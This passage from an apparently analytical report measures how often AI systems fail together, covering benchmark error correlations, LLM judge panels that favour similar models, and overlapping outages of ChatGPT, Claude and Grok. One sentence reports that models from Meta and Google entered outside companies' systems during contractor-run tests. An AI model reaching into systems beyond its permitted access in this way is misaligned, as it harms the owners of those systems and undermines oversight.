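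Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but the limited precision of the arithmetic can make the results differ. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

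Knight and Leveson suggest that different programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Their published counts give a variance ratio of 1.47, which looks modest beside a tenfold excess of joint failures because, when failures are rare, most of the variance comes from programs failing alone.

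*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It combined five of these systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

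That is a smaller excess than the students', but the count ignores how many programs fail on each test. Ron and colleagues also took majority votes in every trio of programs. The average trio's vote failed on 131 tests, against 387 for the average single program. A trio's vote can fail only if at least two of its members fail, so the average pair must have failed together on at least 44 tests. For the students' programs, the figure is 13. The VR of the AI-written programs is therefore at least 6, compared with 1.47 for the students'.

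Voting still helped, since 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. The programs had several recurring faults, and Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, the results are similar to what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault that showed on all 429 tests, which would leave 11,890 trios with no failures.

### A null model that allows for difficulty

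Ordinary shuffling treats every task as equally difficult. McCulloch warned that VR responds to differences between samples. Here the samples are tasks, so we should expect a high VR from any test that mixes easy and hard questions. To learn whether systems share more failures than difficulty explains, we can shuffle each system's results only among tasks of similar difficulty.

How we judge the five systems depends on what we know about the six tasks they all failed. Results from many other systems of the same kind might show that the six belong to a group of ten hard tasks, each of which 60% of systems fail, or that every system fails all six.

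| What the null model keeps | Average VR after shuffling | Reading of the observed 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's failure rate | 1 | Far more shared failure than chance |
| Also a group of ten hard tasks | 2.2 | Still more than chance |
| Also six tasks that every system fails | 3.3 | No more than difficulty explains |

With ten hard tasks, difficulty explains a little over half of the excess above 1, and the rest is still about eight standard deviations beyond chance. If every system fails the six tasks, difficulty explains all of the excess.

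The measure of task difficulty has to come from outside the failure table. Ecologists can randomise a table of presences while keeping every row and column total, using methods such as the one in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014). On a failure table, this would fix each system's failure rate and the number of systems that fail each task. But VR depends only on those totals, so it would be the same in every randomised table. A researcher would need another statistic, such as the number of failures that two particular systems share, though in the example that number could not change either.

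One solution is to estimate a question's difficulty from other models' answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) scores a question's difficulty for each of four models by how many of the other three answer it correctly. A single model would be a poor guide, because its errors reflect both the question's difficulty and its own weaknesses, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) observes. Several models have a similar problem if they learned from the same texts. A false claim that is common on the web would make a question difficult for all of them, even if most people find it easy. The null model would then attribute their shared errors to the question's difficulty.

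Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones and implies a variance ratio (VR) of about 4.1. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

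Kohli then grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for only a small part of the shared failure. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones that mislead models, and difficulty measured on other models would probably explain more. The labels are also uncertain where people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable answers.

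Whether difficulty matters depends on the purpose. Knight and Leveson note that, in operation, it makes no difference why programs fail on the same input. For someone who relies on the five systems, the relevant figures are the raw VR and the 6% of tasks that all of them fail. The null model is useful for deciding whether to replace one of the systems. If all the shared failure comes from tasks that every available system fails, replacing one will not help.

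### The same task or the same wrong answer

Two systems that fail the same question may give the same wrong answer or different ones, but a failure table does not record which wrong answer each system gave. The difference matters to anyone who compares answers without knowing the right one, because they can notice a disagreement but not an error that every system shares. If five systems all fail a question with four options and each picks one of the three wrong answers at random, all five agree only once in 81 times.

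Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, can be calculated from a failure table. It equals (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is the share of tasks on which two systems are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if they failed independently. Any two of the five systems are both right on 86 tasks and both wrong on 6, so c is 0.92. Since e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, error consistency is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. When two systems have equal failure rates, error consistency equals the correlation between their failures, which is also the VR of the pair minus 1.

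Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the index so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their chance-adjusted index, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If the models give one answer with certainty and the questions have four options, then

CAPA = (share of identical answers − e′)/(1 − e′), with e′ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3,

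where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. For two of the five systems, e′ is 0.813. CAPA is 0.57 if they always give the same wrong answer on the six shared tasks and 0.25 if they never do. It stays above zero in the second case because the systems are right together more often than independent ones would be.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for nine judge models and 39 other models on a set of difficult exam questions. The judges also graded the other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. Changing the judge does not remove this bias if the new judge makes similar mistakes.

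They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Difficulty alone might produce some of this trend, since CAPA's independent model fails questions at random, regardless of difficulty. If systems fail 60% of ten hard tasks and 4.4% of ninety easy ones, independently within each group, their failures have a correlation of 0.31. If they stop failing the easy tasks but still fail 60% of the hard ones, the correlation rises to 0.57, although they share no new weakness.

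In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave matching answers more often. Pairs of more accurate models also did so more often, even after allowing for company and architecture. Accurate models may err mainly on questions with one especially plausible wrong option, which would also raise the rate of matching answers.

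Random choice is a weak baseline for the same reason. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replaced it with one that varies by question. They ran 38 models five times on every question in ten sets. Where at least one of two models erred, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the rate expected from the pair's own error rates and from how often the other 36 models agree when they are wrong. On average, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected.

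Tieman and Markou, who borrowed response diversity from ecology, estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much better their texts compress together than separately. The texts were replies to unrelated open-ended prompts. The corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers in all ten question sets, but the link was weak, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.22. The baseline accounts for tempting options but not fully for difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate instead of the rate for each question.

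### Panels of judges and forecasters

Several 2026 studies measured how much models' errors overlap when the models act as a panel. The last column of the table shows the VR each result implies if all the errors have equal variances.

| Study | Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent systems | VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
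| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The variance ratio (VR) depends on the number of members in a panel, as it does on the number of species in a community. It is highest for the largest panel and lowest for the smallest, the three forecasters, even though their errors are the most strongly correlated.

The studies differ on whether mixing model families reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors, though one of its data sets showed a family effect. Even at an average correlation of 0.34, any number of judges is equivalent to at most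 1/0.34, or about 2.9, independent ones.

Correlated judges can still be useful. The SynthAVE panel outperformed each of its members, but Kohli's panel did not reliably beat its best member. It was right on 72.0% of the main items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and was clearly worse than the best judge on two other sets.

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors between models could affect job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. This comparison exaggerates the role of error because all the firms used the same job description, so even perfectly accurate firms would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%.

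### Which tasks go into the table

The choice of tasks can change the result as much as the choice of systems. The next table shows the results for the five systems on different selections of tasks.

| Tasks included | Number of tasks | Failure rate of each system | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 100 | 10% | 3.2 |
| The original plus 900 easy tasks that no system fails | 1,000 | 1% | 3.4 |
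| Only tasks that at least one system failed | 26 | 38% | 2.4 |
| All except the six that every system failed | 94 | 4% | 0.82 |

A test designer might drop the six tasks because they look unsolvable or badly worded. The remaining failures never overlap, so VR falls below 1 and the systems appear to offset one another.

Developers commonly filter or rebuild tests around the questions that current models still get wrong, according to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test of Chinese fortune-telling rules, all six models were right on 45% of the questions and none was right on 8%. The paper warns that choosing questions by model results can change the spread of difficulty. A model whose errors were used to choose the questions will also look weaker on them than on new ones.

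Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect to removing hard tasks. If the key is wrong, every system that answers correctly counts as failing. This adds a joint failure, just as a year of heavy observer effort raises every species' count.

Test questions sometimes appear in models' training data, and the models can then answer them from memory. This can raise or lower the measured synchrony of their failures. Suppose five systems each fail 20% of unfamiliar questions independently, and half the test has leaked to all of them. None of them fails any leaked question, so the variance ratio rises from 1 to 1.44 even though the systems share no weakness. If two such systems had each memorised a different half of the test, their failures would have a correlation of −0.11.

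*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides the only available check on whether leaks affect the results. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing the questions that showed signs of leakage. Leaks had little effect in this comparison, but it covers only three models and one set of forecasting questions.

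Near-perfect scores make the failure table almost uninformative. If two systems each fail one task in a set of 1,000, their correlation is 1 if they fail the same task and about −0.001 if they don't, so the result depends on a single task. Short tests can also miss strong dependence. If Knight and Leveson had run 1,000 tests instead of a million, they would have expected only 1.3 tests on which two or more programs failed, and they would have rejected independence at the 0.05 level only about a third of the time.

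The problem is worse for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Testing on harder tasks would produce more failures to compare, but two systems that fail together on hard tasks may not fail together on the easy ones they handle in use.

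## Measuring whether AI systems fail at the same time

AI services can also fail by not answering, and a record of these outages is closer to what ecologists measure than a failure table is. Each row is an hour instead of a year, each column is a service instead of a species, and a cell holds a 1 if the service was down. Autocorrelation matters again because the hours have an order, and a service that is down at noon will often still be down at one o'clock.

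### Three records and their flaws

Companies that run AI services usually announce outages on a public status page. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers these announcements for eight services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, up to August 2024. Each company decides how to count its outages. OpenAI counts a minute in which only a small share of users lose access as 0.3 minutes. On that scale, Claude's 3,017 minutes of outage over 14 months count as 983. Announcements can also be late or missing. During one outage in April 2024, users began reporting trouble with ChatGPT at about 17:30, but OpenAI's timeline starts at 17:56. When a cloud failure hit Ring doorbells in October 2025, Tom's Guide (2025) noticed that Ring's status page still listed no incidents.

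Testing AI systems repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks would reveal a different kind of failure, in which a service answers but does worse than usual. A researcher could give several systems the same 500 tasks every week and look for weeks in which their scores drop together. Because answers vary at random, the weekly score of a system that usually gets 80% right can have a standard deviation of up to 1.8 percentage points, so a shared drop of two points would be hard to notice. Better models and leaked tasks may also raise every system's score over time, and this shared trend could be mistaken for synchrony.

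Databases of reported AI incidents cover more kinds of failure, but their dates depend on when people come forward. If one company discloses a fault, and three others then find and disclose similar ones from their own records, the count for that month is four, even if the faults happened years apart. The databases also contain duplicates and errors. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, has two computer-written entries for a single morning of outages on 3 September 2026. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Google's Gemini among the affected services. *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) omits Gemini, adds the coding tool Cursor and dates the outage to June 2024.

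### What the outage data show

Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's failures were rarer than Claude's but took longer to fix. Failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic had strong weekly and monthly patterns. OpenAI was better at keeping a fault in one service from affecting its others.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled the largest collection, merging 8,189 reports from 30 providers into 5,868 separate incidents between January 2025 and October 2026. Merging was necessary because one company, Moonshot, had filed 35 hourly reports about a single outage. Wu lists 838 hours of disruptions for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI, 5% to 6% of the period for each, counting only those that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours. The companies' own figures are far lower. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8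 and 13 hours of downtime.

The gap matters because the overlap expected by chance depends on how long each service is down. If outages at the two companies were independent, they would coincide for about three minutes in 90 days based on the companies' figures, but for more than six hours based on Wu's. Whether an observed overlap looks unusual could therefore depend on how an outage is defined.

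User complaints don't depend on the companies' definitions, but they have other problems. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes an analysis that counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints on the website Downdetector. Across four AI services, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which 39 were Claude's. Claude was gaining users quickly, so part of the rise may reflect its larger user base. Days are also too coarse for measuring overlap. Because Claude was over the threshold on 39 of 90 days, an unrelated service's day over the threshold would have a 43% chance of coinciding with one of Claude's.

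Infrastructure appears as a leading cause of outages in both Wu's registry and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft. Where companies gave a cause, Wu attributes 27% of disruptions to a cloud supplier and 19% to overload. But 95% of status reports give no cause, and the shares may be different for those.

### Failures with a shared cause

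Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. When it failed on 20 October 2025, users lost access to ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity, and Amazon's Alexa+ also had trouble, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) explains that the fault affected DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI's problem was in its login system. The models may have been working normally, but people could not reach them.

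Cloudflare, which delivers content for about 20% of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the affected services, notes reported problems at Claude, and gives the downtime as about five and a half hours. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions and rules out an attack.

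In both cases, an outside failure affected AI services the way a drought affects the plants in a meadow. Testing can also be a shared cause. In 2026, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor. These would appear as two failures in an incident count, though one test set-up may have caused both.

### When users switch to another service

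It is less clear what linked the outages of 3 September 2026. The times below are Pacific Time.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | 8:17, then further errors | A routing error |

The times come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI resolved the further errors at 9:15 according to ITPro, but at 9:55 according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). All three services were therefore down together for between 34 minutes and about an hour and a half, depending on how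 the reports are read.

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologized to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic leases computing from SpaceXAI but had not said whether its own fault was related. The large cloud providers reported no downtime. ITPro also mentions speculation that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok, which fits that explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and one morning of outages is too little evidence to settle the question. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier case in which Claude and Perplexity had trouble during a longer ChatGPT outage. Switching or a shared cause could also explain that case.

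When one AI service fails, users who switch would add to the load on the others, whereas a decline in one species tends to relieve its competitors. Suppose three services each handle 100 requests a second and can handle up to 130. If one fails and half its users switch, divided equally between the other two, each of those gets 125 and stays within capacity. If two fail, the third gets 200 and fails too. Visitor numbers would then show compensatory dynamics, with one service gaining users whenever another lost them, even as the outages became synchronous. A failure could relieve another service only if the two shared a scarce resource, such as a crowded data centre.

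Wu counted new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where developers may use AI to write code. While OpenAI was down, these programs appeared at 0.68 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.94. Some developers seem to have waited instead of switching to another service, although the blockchain does not record which service anyone used.

### Two services with 20 shared hours

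Suppose two services are each down for 100 hours out of 10,000 (about fourteen months), with 20 of those hours overlapping. If their outages were independent, they would be down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1 hour. Their covariance is 0.002 − 0.0001 = 0.0019, and each has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so their correlation is only 0.19 and the variance ratio (VR) is 1.19. The table shows how these figures change with the number of shared hours.

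| Hours both are down | Correlation | VR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |

If one service is the backup for the other, it will be down in 20% of the hours when it is needed, instead of the 1% expected if the services failed independently, even though a VR of 1.19 suggests weak synchrony. For two services that are each down half the time, the same VR would mean only 19% more joint downtime than independence predicts. VR understates joint failure here because each service spends 80 hours down alone, and these hours contribute most of the variance. Covariance hides rare joint crashes in the same way when species crash together only in droughts. A report on AI services should therefore give the joint-failure frequency beside VR, which here is 20 hours in 10,000, or 20 times the number expected by chance.

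Offsetting would be even harder to detect. If the two services never failed together, VR would still be 0.99. If each service's 100 hours of failure consisted of 25 four-hour outages, independent services would have no overlap in about two out of three such records. Rejecting independence at the 0.05 level would take nearly eight years of data without an overlap.

### A design for monitoring

The researcher should choose services from different companies before looking at their outages. Several services from one company count as one system, since a fault in one may spread to the others. A product built on another company's model also counts as one system with that model. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* notes that Cursor attributed its own trouble on 3 September to Grok and Claude, so treating it as a separate system would guarantee joint failures.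 The researcher should also record each service's suppliers, including cloud companies, networks and any data centres it leases, and can then count joint failures with and without the hours when a supplier was down.

The researcher could measure outages directly by sending every service the same short request every five minutes and recording whether a valid answer arrives within a minute. An hourly check would miss a half-hour outage half the time. The requests should come from at least two networks, because a fault in the researcher's own connection would make every service appear to be down. Status pages are still useful for the causes they report, and *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects incident reports automatically.

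The null model has to keep the hours of each outage together. For two independent services with 25 four-hour outages each, shuffling individual hours gives about a one in fifty chance of four or more shared hours. Cyclic shifts, which keep each outage whole, give about one in ten. Shifting by whole weeks also preserves the weekly rhythm that Chu and colleagues found, so two services don't appear linked just because both tend to fail at busy times. If outages become more common over the years, the shifts should stay within each quarter. Two services then have 13 possible alignments per quarter and 28,561 over a year. Wu used a similar comparison for a different purpose, matching outages with the same hours on nearby days and on the same weekday in the three preceding weeks.

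Researchers should report synchrony separately for each timescale. Two growing services may both have more downtime in the same months, giving a high VR for monthly totals, and still never be down in the same hour. The monthly pattern would matter to someone budgeting for lost time, but not to someone who needs a backup. For short timescales, researchers should report shared downtime and the order in which outages begin. If switching causes failures, they should tend to start soon after another service's outage, whereas a failing supplier should often take down several services at nearly the same moment.

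How reliable a conclusion is depends on the number of separate joint events, not the number of shared hours. The 20 hours in the example could be ten two-hour events or one 20-hour event. The next table shows how many joint events we might expect on average in a record of that length, given the number observed and assuming they occur independently of one another.

| Joint events observed | 95% confidence interval for the average number |
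|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |

One event shows that joint failure is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often to expect it with much precision. With ten events, the estimated rate is correct to within a factor of about two, which is a reasonable minimum before drawing conclusions. Comparing two periods, or two pairs of services, would take twenty or more events in each. An outage that takes down six services counts as one event, although it affects fifteen pairs. The AWS, Cloudflare and September 2026 outages happened within eleven months, and at that rate it would take about three years to record ten events of that size.
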